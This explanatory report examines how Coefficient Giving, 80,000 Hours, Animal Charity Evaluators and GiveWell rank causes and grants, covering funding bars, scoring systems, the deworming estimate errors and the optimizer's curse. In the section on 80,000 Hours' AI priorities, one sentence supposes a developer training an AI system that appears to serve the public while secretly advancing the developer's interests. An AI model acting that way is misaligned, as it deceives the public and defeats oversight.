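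The three-factor formula has no weights, so a tenfold difference in any factor changes the result tenfold. Giving tractability less weight can still make sense to correct for bad guesses. Suppose two causes are equally neglected, and the first is five times as important, but staff guess that it is only a tenth as tractable. The formula then scores the second cause twice as high. If staff usually exaggerate such differences, and the real difference in tractability is about threefold, the first cause is better.

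The funder's main example is its early support for the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which campaigns for more homes. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), many academics in the early and mid-2010s believed that zoning rules pushed up the cost of housing, but almost nobody was organising to change them. A few small grants to Californian groups and the movement's first conference made Open Philanthropy the movement's biggest funder. Campaigners have since won City of Yes in New York and California's SB 79 law, which Berger expects to allow hundreds of thousands of new homes.

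This is Coefficient Giving's own interpretation of its history, and Berger made the early housing grants himself. Housing reform was also chosen as an example after it had succeeded. A fair test would compare the results of every cause that looked intractable at the start, including those that still do, with the results of causes that looked promising. Coefficient Giving doesn't offer that comparison, and the letter has no estimate of how much of the reform would have happened without its money. Housing reform also had very few funders at first, so its success supports looking for neglected causes at least as much as it supports ignoring low tractability.

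### What moves the bar?

The funder has raised and lowered the bar several times, and its meaning has also changed. The last column shows how much the funder would pay for one year of healthy life at each level.

| Date | Bar | Cost of a healthy year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2019 | 100 | $500 |
| 2019 | 1,000 | $50 |
| November 2021 | 1,000 | $100 |
| July 2022 | 1,100–1,200 | $83–91 |
| October 2023 | just over 2,000 | just under $50 |
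| December 2025 | about 2,000 | $50 |
| July 2026 | about 1,000 | $100 |

The funder first set its bar at the value of giving cash to very poor people, which it thought it could always do instead. In 2019 it raised the bar to the value of the best work that GiveWell's top charities couldn't yet afford, and re-examined its American causes.

In 2021 Open Philanthropy kept its bar at 1,000 but doubled the value of a healthy year in its units from $50,000 to $100,000. This favoured health over income, so the estimated return on a vitamin A programme in Kenya rose from 747 to 977, while the return on cash transfers didn't change. On GiveWell's usual mix of health and income benefits, the new weights alone would have raised the bar to about 1,300. Open Philanthropy kept it at 1,000 mainly because it expected more money to be available, both its own and other donors'. This made the bar much easier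 to meet for grants that only improved health, until the increase to 2,000 in 2023 returned the standard for those grants to roughly its 2019 level.

Berger and Oehlsen gave three reasons for raising the bar in 2023. The funder's assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021, it planned to spend less on global health than it had expected, and its newer programmes were finding more grants with high returns. Only the third reason concerns the quality of the opportunities. By the end of 2025, the assets of Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's largest funder, had risen by roughly 50%. But according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025), the bar hardly fell, partly because newer funds such as the one for lead had found more cost-effective work.

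Seven months later Coefficient Giving halved the bar, mainly because it expected Good Ventures and other donors to give much more. If those donors will soon pay for the most cost-effective programmes, a dollar saved for later will do less good, so it makes sense to spend more now, at lower returns. The funder also thought that advanced AI might make the world much richer and reduce the need for aid. It warned that the expected donations depended on "some extremely volatile assets" and might never arrive. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* takes this to mean wealth from AI companies, and concludes that the budget for bed nets now depends on AI.

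A grant with an estimated return of 1,500 would therefore have passed in 2022, failed in 2024 and passed again in late 2026, even if nothing about the project had changed. Moving the bar keeps the grants in the same order but can greatly change how much each area receives. Coefficient Giving thinks returns fall more slowly with extra spending at GiveWell than in research and advocacy, so a lower bar allows far more spending at GiveWell. It raised its 2026 commitment there from $175 million to $1 billion.

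GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) describes a similar rule. GiveWell sets its threshold at the level above which it expects to be able to fund everything. Lowering the threshold from eight times its benchmark to six may add about $90 million in grants this year.

In 2025, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell each estimated the returns on a sample of the other's grants. They agreed closely about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient Giving rated its own roughly three times as cost-effective as GiveWell did, compared with 1.27 times in 2022. Many of these grants are for research or policy, where GiveWell is more sceptical about the chance of success. This gap is larger than any change in the bar since 2019. Coefficient Giving responded by giving both sets of researchers equal weight when converting between the two scales. That was the main reason its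 estimate of GiveWell's grants rose by 44% relative to its own grants.

### Catastrophic risks and AI

The numerical bar applies to most of the global health and wellbeing programmes. According to Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms*, farm animal welfare has a separate bar, and staff rank grants for reducing catastrophic risks in tiers from 1 to 5.

The tiers date from a review that began in November 2022, when the funder paused most new commitments in this area. Staff ranked past grants, worked out the annual cost of funding everything down to a given tier, and decided, relying heavily on intuition, to fund tiers 1 to 4 and some of tier 5. Only about 40% of the money they had granted in the previous 18 months went to grants that would have ranked in tier 4 or better. The tiers show which grants staff prefer but not by how much, so nobody can use them to compare an AI grant with a vaccine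 programme that returns 2,000.

*Should Open Philanthropy build detailed quantitative models which estimate global catastrophic risk?* pointed out in February 2024 that the funder had spent $828 million on global catastrophic risks without publishing such a model. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. The funder approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after first discussing it.

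Its AI staff do think about marginal returns. The same account mentions grants "clearly above our bar". In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a staff member wrote that some groups could use more money well, but not above "our ROI bar on the current margin". Neither source gives a figure for the bar or an estimated return for any grant, so outsiders can't tell how often staff calculate a return and how often they just judge that a grant is good enough.

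The head of one American AI policy group has complained that the main AI safety funders use no written scoring system, and that the group never learned what results its donors expected. Scoring each application would make the funders' reasoning easier to check, and Dawes's studies suggest it might improve their decisions. But the scores would still depend on guesses about how each project reduces the risk of catastrophe.

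The three criteria still influence this work. In early 2025 staff concluded that better AI models had made experimental safety research more tractable, and that the field was now short of money and people rather than useful research ideas. Coefficient Giving increased its grants for technical safety research that year from $46 million to $157 million. Although the funder distrusts long-range predictions of tractability, it evidently still acts when tractability seems to change.

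Neglectedness has become harder to apply. Coefficient Giving expects a lot of new money for AI safety, which would normally be a reason to give less, but it is giving more so that organisations can hire and expand before the money arrives. Staff time is now its main constraint in this area. If investigating a $20 million grant takes as long as investigating a $200,000 one, a grantmaker may do more good with the larger grant even if it achieves less per dollar.

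Berger wants the whole organisation to spend less time on marginal trade-offs. Many of its best grants had returns far above its funding bar, but became possible only after staff had found a founder or helped to create an organisation. Staff would not have identified these grants by estimating what the next dollar would do among existing groups.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) takes the same approach to finding new causes. It invites proposals for funds that would each tackle one important, underfunded problem under a single accountable manager, as the lead fund does. Coefficient Giving will also favour funds that could absorb $100 million or more from other donors over the next several years. A problem that $5 million would solve could do badly on that criterion even if the return were excellent.

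## How have career advisers and charity evaluators changed their methods?

Coefficient Giving kept the three criteria and added estimated returns to them. 80,000 Hours also kept the criteria. It scored them numerically for several years and then stopped, so its ranking now depends on judgment, much as its first one did. Like 80,000 Hours, Animal Charity Evaluators, which compares charities within a single cause, worried that its numbers would mislead readers, but it published ranges instead of dropping the numbers.

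### Marks out of five

Soon after publishing its 2013 checklist, 80,000 Hours used it to compare eleven causes. 80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?* gave each cause marks relative to the others, where 5 meant very high and 1 meant low. These are the first six, in the published order:

| Cause | Importance | Tractability | Uncrowdedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritisation research | 5 | 4 | 5 |
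| Promoting effective altruism | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Global catastrophic risks | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Research policy and infrastructure | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Ending factory farming | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Global health | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The order doesn't quite follow from the marks. Adding them would put research policy below both factory farming and global health, and multiplying them would put it just below factory farming. 80,000 Hours told readers not to read much into the order and said the marks did not correspond to any scale.

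Some of the scores relied partly on direct estimates. 80,000 Hours supported its high score for promoting effective altruism by calculating that every dollar invested in GiveWell and Giving What We Can, a group that asks people to pledge part of their income, had moved more than $7 to high-priority work. Global health got a 5 for tractability because trials had shown that bed nets and similar measures work, at a cost of several thousand dollars per life saved. Catastrophic risks got a 2 because it was so unclear what would reduce them.

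80,000 Hours was working on both of the top-ranked causes. It acknowledged the conflict of interest, but argued that it had chosen this work because it already thought these causes were the best. It was more worried about future bias, since it might be reluctant to abandon work it had started. Its reason for choosing the work explains how the scores could be honest, but does not replace an independent assessment of the causes.

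### From marks to points

By 2016, 80,000 Hours had numerical scores and an online quiz that let people change the assumptions behind them. On the original assumptions, according to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, risks from AI were over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries. Multiplying the old marks, which ran from 1 to 5, would have put global catastrophic risks only a third ahead of global health. The two comparisons don't cover exactly the same causes, and nobody had designed the old marks for multiplying. But the new scores were logarithmic, so they could show that one problem was a thousand times bigger than another, which a scale from 1 to 5 can't do.

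80,000 Hours had some rules to prevent extreme scores. Unless it had searched thoroughly, it assumed that people were already spending at least $1 million on a problem, however obscure. This limited the neglectedness score to 10 points out of 12. It also avoided the infinite scores that Plant had found in the Founders Pledge version. If a problem had a lot of money but few staff, the assessor used whichever of the two measures gave the lower neglectedness score.

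People choosing a career could add up to four points, a factor of 100, for personal fit. Someone exceptionally well suited to one problem and badly suited to another could therefore reasonably choose the first, even if it had a lower score.

Even with the points system, 80,000 Hours thought it sensible to compare the cost-effectiveness of past interventions directly where good data existed and the results shared a unit, as in health. It thought this was extremely hard for political advocacy, original research and fields with no well-studied interventions. Those are common kinds of work on the problems it ranked highest.

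The scores also helped explain the ranking, because they showed a difference in scale that the short summaries obscured. In *Seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k*, a reader couldn't see why AI ranked so far above factory farming. The summaries called AI's potential impact "very large" and factory farming's "large", rated both problems moderately tractable, and made factory farming sound slightly more neglected. 80,000 Hours replied that the order was partly an overall judgment, but pointed to the scores. It had scored the two problems similarly for neglectedness and solvability, but thought the scale of AI risk was 100 to 1,000 times larger, mainly because AI might affect humanity's survival or long-term future.

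### Why did 80,000 Hours drop the scores?

The scores seem to have fallen out of use gradually. A list of example scores from 2017 was still online in 2022, when *EAs underestimate uncertainty in cause prioritisation* quoted the warning attached to it. In the warning, 80,000 Hours said it had last updated some of the scores in 2016, some could easily be wrong by a couple of points, and the scores might be too spread out. The post took this literally and concluded that factory farming could easily be as pressing as AI.

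By October 2024, 80,000 Hours had moved away from numerical scores. Its website director, Arden Koehler, wrote in *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank* that it did so because the calculations weren't really the basis for the staff's views and the numbers suggested more precision than the staff had.

A range can address false precision. The other reason is more serious, because publishing scores that don't determine a ranking misleads readers about where it comes from. Dropping the scores made the list less misleading in that respect but harder to check. The reader who asked about factory farming would now have only the written arguments to assess.

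Another participant suggested building a new model from the factors that did drive the staff's views, and combining people's rankings by a formal rule. Koehler was unsure that a new model would be much better, since it would probably still look too precise. 80,000 Hours also had only two research staff at the time. Dawes's studies of simple formulas give some support to the participant's suggestion.

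Koehler added that the three criteria still substantially drive the organisation's views. 80,000 Hours therefore dropped only the arithmetic, and it didn't switch to direct estimates. Founders Pledge's 2019 version had kept more of the arithmetic.

### Who decides the order now?

One staff member is responsible for the list. Koehler held this role at the time of the explanation, and surveyed staff and outside advisers for their personal rankings, discussed the results with colleagues and then decided how to combine them. 80,000 Hours' *Research process and principles* says there is "no formula" for this. Koehler acknowledged that the person responsible can have an outsized influence. The survey results aren't public.

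Koehler also started from the existing list and updated it. This makes the ranking more stable, since one unusual survey is unlikely to overturn it. But the old list reflects years of research and opinion, so mistakes from when causes were scored could remain in the ranking even though the scores are no longer used.

80,000 Hours expects specialists to overrate the importance of their own fields, because people usually become experts in subjects they already consider important, so it also consults generalists and applies its own judgment. But most of the people it consults share its basic worldview, and Coefficient Giving, whose research it often uses, is also its biggest funder. 80,000 Hours says it would probably find it hard to discover if its worldview were deeply mistaken.

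### Factory farming rises and climate change falls

In October 2024, 80,000 Hours moved factory farming into its top category of problems and climate change out of it. Its *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) justified both moves using importance, tractability and neglectedness.

It gave neglectedness as its first reason for moving climate change out of the top category. Annual climate spending had almost doubled, from about $640 billion in 2019/20 to $1,265 billion, more than 3,000 times the $410 million spent on tackling factory farming. But if returns are logarithmic, doubling spending only halves the value of the next dollar, which would have lowered climate change's score by 0.6 points on the old scale. Climate change already received vastly more funding than factory farming when it was in the top category, so the recent increase can't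 explain much of the move.

The reduction in scale could explain more. In 2014, existing policies implied about 3.9°C of warming by 2100, but by 2024 the projection was about 2.7°C. One model cited by 80,000 Hours predicts 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if the world warms by 4.1°C, and 9 million if it warms by 2.4°C. A ninefold difference in deaths would be worth almost two points, although the gap between the model's two temperatures is somewhat larger than the fall in projected warming. 80,000 Hours also thought climate change much less likely to cause human extinction than AI, pandemics or nuclear war. Because the organisation gives so much weight to future generations, this lower risk of extinction probably mattered more than the predicted deaths.

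Factory farming moved up in 80,000 Hours' ranking even though it seems to have become less neglected. The organization's scoring framework had put spending on it at under $100 million a year, less than a quarter of the 2024 figure, though part of the difference may come from different counting methods. 80,000 Hours promoted it mostly for moral reasons. Research by Rethink Priorities had made it hard to defend extremely low estimates of animals' capacity to suffer. 80,000 Hours also gave some weight to the possibility that people can do little to influence the distant future, or that the future won't be good on balance. Either would strengthen the case for reducing suffering now. The organization concluded that factory farming was roughly as pressing as nuclear weapons, but still less pressing than AI.

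These judgments are hard to put into a formula, which helps explain why the scores didn't determine the ranking. But the update still used figures for neglectedness, which depend heavily on definitions. In October 2024, 80,000 Hours said that climate change received about 10 times as much money as biosecurity. It now says that preventing engineered pandemics receives $1–2 billion a year, about 1/500th of what climate change gets. Biosecurity is a broader field, so both figures could be right, but the fiftyfold difference between them equals 3.4 points on the old scale, on which 80,000 Hours was reasonably confident in a ranking when the gap was four points.

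### How does 80,000 Hours justify the emphasis on AI?

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the top problem since 2016, but as a single entry, mostly about AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human interests. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (June 2025) added another entry near the top for the use of AI by small groups to seize power. For example, a developer could train a system that appears to serve the public but secretly advances the developer's interests. So few people were working on this problem that 80,000 Hours thought it might be even more important to work on than the risk of AI taking over. It also said the problem could look less pressing once more people had studied it.

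The same update removed building effective altruism, global priorities research and improving institutional decision-making. The first two were the successors to the two causes that had topped the first list. All three help people solve other problems, and 80,000 Hours had always found it hard to rank them against those problems. It still considers them very important and describes its own strategy as work of this kind.

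Nuclear weapons became part of a broader entry on conflict between great powers. Meanwhile the number of AI entries grew. 80,000 Hours now names seven core problems and six emerging priorities, and six of these thirteen are directly about AI:

- loss of control
- extreme power concentration
- the moral status of digital minds
- gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over control to AI bit by bit
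- AI-enhanced decision making
- catastrophic AI misuse

80,000 Hours warned in its scoring framework that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones. Dividing AI into several problems makes some of them look extremely neglected, while combining nuclear weapons with great power conflict makes the combined problem look less neglected. 80,000 Hours said it reorganised the list partly for clarity, and there is no sign that it was trying to favour AI. But the changes make it harder to compare the current ranking with earlier ones.

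80,000 Hours justifies its emphasis on AI mainly by scale. It thinks the development of AI might be the most consequential event in history and could lead to human extinction. It also argues that AI is advancing too fast for people to wait until the risks are clear, and that AI could affect every other problem on the list. Urgency isn't one of the three criteria, but it can be counted under them if work will be less effective later.

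Its other argument is that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide are working to reduce the risks. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, meaning they try to make AI systems pursue the intended goals and keep them under human control. Under the old scoring system, 10,000 workers would give AI 4 points for neglectedness and 1,000 would give it 6. AI led factory farming by four to six points on scale, so even the lower neglectedness score wouldn't have put it below factory farming. Coefficient Giving's growing spending on AI safety therefore weakens the case for AI but doesn't overturn it, as long as that estimate of scale is right.

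80,000 Hours thinks that AI and pandemics would plausibly remain the top problems even for people who cared only about humans alive today, if they still expected transformative AGI as soon as 2030. The ranking would change more if those people also rejected its views on AI. Its forecasts about AI may therefore matter more to the ranking than its concern for the distant future.

The type of evidence also changes further up the list. For global health, 80,000 Hours compares the $3,000 cost of saving a life through effective charities with the more than $1 million that government agencies in rich countries are willing to pay. For factory farming, it cites campaigns that cost about $85 million over ten years and have already spared around a billion chickens from cages, or roughly 12 per dollar. Both are direct estimates, though of average rather than marginal cost-effectiveness. For future generations,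 it instead argues from scale and neglectedness. If humanity lasts 100 million years, with one generation per century, a million generations are still to come. This figure indicates how much could be at stake but doesn't measure how much of it one more worker could protect.

80,000 Hours' old points could be converted into estimates of impact. According to its conversion table, one extra person working on a problem with 28 points would reduce existential risk by 0.001%. 80,000 Hours called such figures extremely approximate and advised against relying on them. Readers could still judge whether the estimate was believable, whereas the present ranking gives them no equivalent figure.

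Comparisons between AI and other problems may also become less reliable. Since deciding in April 2025 to concentrate on AGI, 80,000 Hours has stopped actively investigating problems unrelated to AI, and it warns that its views on them are unlikely to stay current. If someone found a much better way to reduce factory farming, its list of problems might not change. This matters little to someone who already wants to work on AI, but someone choosing between AI and animals would benefit from newer research on animals.

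### Ranges instead of single figures

Animal Charity Evaluators, which 80,000 Hours helped to found, has an easier comparison to make because all the charities it assesses help animals. It can measure them in animal lives spared or years of suffering averted per dollar. The group's *Our Use of Cost-Effectiveness Estimates* explains why it published such figures and what could go wrong.

It had repeatedly struggled to convince readers that the estimates were rough, and feared that some would choose a charity using the numbers alone. It also worried about making weak evidence look strong. For example, very few studies had tested whether handing out leaflets changes what people eat, but publishing an estimate for leafleting could make the question look settled. Some advocates might also object to putting numbers on animals' lives.

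Animal Charity Evaluators still considered direct estimates one of the best ways to find highly cost-effective programmes. It used the same methods and data for similar charities so that readers could compare them. Publishing the estimates let people find and change the assumptions they disagreed with instead of building a model from scratch.

In 2016 Animal Charity Evaluators replaced single cost-effectiveness figures with ranges, each meant to be wide enough for staff to feel 90% confident that it contained the true value. The ranges show readers how uncertain the staff are, but the staff may be overconfident, as the people in MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment were. The organisation also had its researchers practise judging their own confidence, which addresses overconfidence more directly than publishing a range does.

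Animal Charity Evaluators always weighed its cost-effectiveness estimates alongside qualitative evidence and other considerations, so it could keep publishing them without implying that they settled its recommendations. 80,000 Hours had also told readers that it didn't simply follow its scores. But it concluded that the scores had little influence on its choice of problems, whereas Animal Charity Evaluators continued to find its estimates useful for choosing between charities.

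| Organisation | Earlier method | Later method | Reason given | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Checklist, then marks out of five, then logarithmic points | Judgment informed by the three criteria and surveys | Scores didn't drive its views and looked too precise | Kept the criteria, dropped the scores |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | Single-figure estimates alongside qualitative evidence | Ranges alongside qualitative evidence, from 2016 | Ranges express uncertainty better | Kept direct estimates, changed how it presented them |
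| Coefficient Giving | Ratings of causes on the three criteria | Criteria for screening, then estimated returns for many funds and grants | Direct estimates are often too hard to make early on | Kept the criteria, added direct estimates |

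## How accurate have direct estimates been?

One way to check a direct estimate is to go through its arithmetic, and another is to compare it with what happened after a funder spent the money. GiveWell has published both kinds of check, and an early one revealed an error of about a hundredfold.

### The deworming estimate

In its early years, GiveWell took most of its cost-effectiveness figures from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a 2006 report by a joint project of the World Bank, the World Health Organization and two other bodies. The report's estimate for treating children for intestinal worms was $3.41 per DALY averted, which made deworming its second most cost-effective health measure, after hygiene promotion.

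In 2011 GiveWell's staff corresponded with six scholars over several months before obtaining the spreadsheet behind this figure. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* describes five errors in the spreadsheet. Correcting them raised the estimated cost to $326.43 per DALY.

Nearly all the benefit in the spreadsheet came from preventing one symptom of roundworm, an impairment of children's mental development. Three mistakes exaggerated it:

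- The calculation used the number of children at risk of the impairment instead of the number who had it, which is only about 5% as large.
- It applied a figure for a million children to a group of about 209,000, which made the impairment look nearly five times as common.
- An official table of disability weights had swapped two symptoms of roundworm. A year with the impairment therefore counted as the loss of 46% of a healthy year, when the correct figure was 2.4%.

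A simple comparison with official figures would have exposed the problem. The inputs implied that school-age children in Latin America lost 11.2 million healthy years to roundworm annually, but the official total for the whole world was 915,000. GiveWell believes an expert on worms would have caught the errors by examining the spreadsheet. Nobody seems to have done so in the five years after publication, even though an article in *The Lancet* and several charity evaluators, including GiveWell, cited the figure.

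GiveWell's *Some considerations against more investment in cost-effectiveness estimates* shows how much the answer moved as staff corrected it:

| Version of the estimate | Cost per DALY |
|---|---|
| As published | $3.41 |
| With the right disability weights for roundworm | $23.92 |
| Also with the right number of sufferers, and the right weights for whipworm | $529 |
| Also with the right duration for one whipworm symptom | $326 |
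| Also counting long-term effects | $138 |

GiveWell thought the corrected figure of $326 for deworming was too high. Its own best estimate was $30–80, which would mean the published figure was too low by a factor of about 9 to 23 rather than 100.

GiveWell concluded that it should probably invest less in such estimates, because they were too simple to describe any particular charity's work and too sensitive to small changes. It thought a more realistic model would be even harder for outsiders to check. William MacAskill, then known as Will Crouch, replied that one bad source doesn't discredit the whole method. He thought the errors were a reason to fund more research on cost-effectiveness, because that research was so easy to improve. Shulman pointed out that the $3.5 million behind the report was tiny next to the billions spent on aid, and suggested paying independent teams to attack the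 most favourable estimates.

GiveWell has since moved towards its critics' position. It now makes and publishes its own estimates, gives them more weight than any other input, and has staff look for flaws in them. Publishing the estimates also helps outsiders find errors. GiveWell (2013) printed an account by one who had worked through its spreadsheets and found a couple more, though none as dramatic.

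### How much should a high estimate change your mind?

An estimate can be far too high even if the spreadsheet contains no mistakes, because many of the inputs are guesses. In an August 2011 post, Karnofsky argued that people should combine an estimate with a prior, which is what they would have expected before seeing the estimate. The less reliable the estimate, the closer the result should stay to the prior.

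GiveWell illustrates this with two restaurants. One has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and the other has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. A website that ranks beers similarly adds ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. Adding the same ten reviews to each restaurant would lower the first one's rating to 3.97 and the second's only to 4.70.

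For charities, Karnofsky used a prior with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, in whatever unit measures the good done. If the estimate's error has a standard deviation of *s*, and both follow a bell curve, then

adjusted value = estimate ÷ (1 + *s*²)

An estimate of 10 then gives these results:

| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
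| 10 | 0.1 |

Karnofsky also considered estimates so rough that the error is as large as the estimate. An estimate of X should then be adjusted to X ÷ (X² + 1), so an estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1 and an estimate of 100 becomes about 0.01. On this model, the more extravagant a poorly supported claim is, the less it should change anyone's mind. He was answering people who thought that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because any imaginable chance of success would give them the highest expected value.

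That conclusion depends heavily on the prior. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 makes a true value of 10 extremely unlikely, so a rough estimate of 10 should barely change the expected value. But the cost-effectiveness of charities seems to vary by factors of ten or more, and Karnofsky noted that the same method works on logarithms. Suppose one standard deviation is a factor of ten, both for the differences between projects and for the error in the estimate. A project that seems 1,000 times as good as a typical one is then probably about 30 times as good, and one that seems a million times as good is probably about 1,000 times as good. Both estimates shrink a lot, but the project with the higher estimate still ranks higher.

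Nobody knows the right prior for a charity. Karnofsky asked whether a deworming charity should start from the average for deworming charities, health charities or all charities, and had no figures for any of them. When the beer website changed the strength of its prior, its rankings changed a lot. He therefore thought that people could rarely make the adjustment by formula and would have to use judgment. Someone using judgment can easily dismiss an estimate merely because they dislike the answer.

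### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. In their simplest example, which the reference entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 too high.

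The curse is weaker when one option really is much better than the others, since it will often win without a lucky error. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation and found that the curse weakens more slowly than they had first reported. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22.

The curse also favours options with weak evidence, because their estimates can be further from the truth. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated an evaluator choosing between 30 projects. The true number of lives saved per million dollars had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100, and the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50. The estimate for the top-ranked project was typically about 25% too high, but choosing that project was still sensible because it was the best one slightly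 more than half the time.

The results were much worse when titotal made half the projects speculative. The estimates for these projects had errors four times as large, but as a group the projects were really no better or worse than the others. A speculative project ranked first in 93% of runs, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring speculative projects and funding the best of the others saved nearly twice as many lives as funding the best-looking speculative one.

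Smith and Winkler propose the same kind of adjustment as Karnofsky. In the simulation, it multiplies well-supported estimates by 0.8 and speculative ones by 0.2, so an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200 if it is well supported and 50 if it is speculative. The evaluator then chooses the right kind of project about 75% of the time. In practice, evaluators have to guess how widely the true values vary and how large the errors are, and a bad guess about either can introduce new mistakes.

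The curse also affects importance, tractability and neglectedness scores. Suppose ten causes are equally good and each deserves 20 points on 80,000 Hours' old scale, where two points represent a factor of ten. If the assessor's totals have random errors with a standard deviation of two points, the top cause will score about 23 on average, which makes it look about 35 times better than it is. The bottom cause will score about 17. The six-point gap between these equally good causes is larger than the four points that made 80,000 Hours reasonably confident in a ranking.

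Choosing without numerical estimates doesn't avoid the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) describes a donor who has only an informal feeling about several options and picks the most promising. Because those feelings contain errors, the donor is still likely to overrate the chosen option. The errors are also harder to correct because nobody can measure them.

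GiveWell argues that its close scrutiny of each programme already reduces the effect of the curse, so it discounts particular results that it distrusts rather than applying a general correction. For example, the evidence that deworming raises later incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment, so GiveWell multiplies the measured effect by 0.13. According to titotal, this is a reasonable precaution, but judging programmes one at a time may still favour the most uncertain ones.

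### Criticism and revisions

In 2022 GiveWell held a contest for criticism of its research, and an essay on how it handles uncertainty won $20,000. When a reader called Froolow listed apparent errors in GiveWell's 2022 model, a GiveWell employee named Andrew replied that each was either not an error or not worth fixing because it wouldn't affect a grant. He accepted that the models were hard to follow and said GiveWell was working on it.

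Some of GiveWell's revisions have been much larger than its critics' corrections. When it changed how it adjusts for the number of worms people carry, its estimate for the END Fund, a deworming charity, rose from 4.8 to 10.5 times the value of giving cash, mainly because of new figures for Angola. GiveWell noted that the change also altered the ranking of the deworming programmes. The earlier ranking had therefore depended partly on one uncertain input.

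### What happened after the grants?

In 2025 GiveWell began publishing "lookbacks", which compare what it expected from a grant with what it believes happened. The table gives the results for five grants or programmes.

| Programme | Expected | Later estimate or result |
|---|---|---|
| New Incentives: cash for vaccinating children in Nigeria | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 |
| Helen Keller Intl: vitamin A for children in Nigeria | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 |
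| Evidence Action: chlorine dispensers in Malawi and Uganda | 5 million users | Under 2 million |
| Against Malaria Foundation: nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo | Child deaths down about 25% | Down about 25% |
| Results for Development: pneumonia treatment in Tanzania | More clinics stocking the medicine | Up from 48% to 90% |

New Incentives did better than expected because enrolling a child cost about $20 instead of $40. Costs dropped as the programme grew and became more efficient, and as the Nigerian currency fell. GiveWell originally estimated that the programme was 11 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, giving cash to very poor people, and now estimates 25 times for the same three states. GiveWell's staff remember that the grant was close to the funding bar at the time, so a slightly more pessimistic guess could have led them to reject one of their best grants.

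Helen Keller Intl's programme did worse because fewer Nigerian children lacked vitamin A than GiveWell had thought, and more would have received it without the programme. GiveWell originally estimated the programme's cost-effectiveness across the whole country at 24 times its benchmark, but its new estimates range from 2 to 11 times, depending on the state. Helen Keller Intl left two states soon after starting work there because GiveWell's estimates for them had fallen below its funding bar. GiveWell thinks the sudden exits may have strained relations with the governments and contributed to a later drop in coverage.

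For both programmes, GiveWell updated its model with newer figures for costs, coverage and disease, but it didn't count deaths. It still relied on earlier research for the effect of a vaccine or vitamin capsule on a child's risk of death. The reviews can also be wrong. Staff found a mistake in GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) 12 days after it went online, and raised their estimate of the deaths prevented by $120 million of grants to New Incentives from about 27,000 to about 45,000.

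Net distribution campaigns reached the provinces of the Democratic Republic of Congo at different times, so GiveWell could compare children born just before a local campaign with children born just after it. *Podcast Episode 29* reports that the campaigns cut the risk of death by around a quarter, which supports the figure in GiveWell's model. This is stronger evidence than an updated model because it uses survey data on which children died.

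The effect of work with governments can be hard to judge. In Tanzania, the government already wanted more clinics to stock the medicine, amoxicillin, and might have managed it without help. Stocks of other medicines also rose, but more slowly, which suggests the programme made some difference. GiveWell (2026) reviewed five programmes of this kind, with grants totalling about $45 million, and concluded they had broadly met their goals. But the data were inconsistent. In India, surveys commissioned by Evidence Action showed a rise of 34 percentage points in the share of schoolchildren taking iron supplements, while government figures showed a rise of 17.

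These grants are too few, and weren't chosen at random, so they can't show whether GiveWell's estimates tend to be too optimistic, as the optimizer's curse predicts. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), programme director Alex Cohen calls the estimates "pretty noisy" and warns against treating a programme estimated at 8 times the benchmark as clearly below a bar of 10 times. The errors so far, of up to about fivefold, are much smaller than the hundredfold error in the deworming spreadsheet, but large enough to put a programme on the wrong side of the bar.

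### A grant that met its targets

Evidence Action's dispensers let people add chlorine to their water when they collect it, which kills germs that cause diarrhoea. GiveWell granted about $65 million for the programme in 2022, estimating that it was 7 times as cost-effective as the benchmark. By the end of 2023, almost everything GiveWell had planned to track looked good. Evidence Action ran about 53,000 dispensers, slightly more than the 51,000 expected, and had spent 8% less than planned. Its surveys found that 56% of people were chlorinating their water, against a forecast of 55%.

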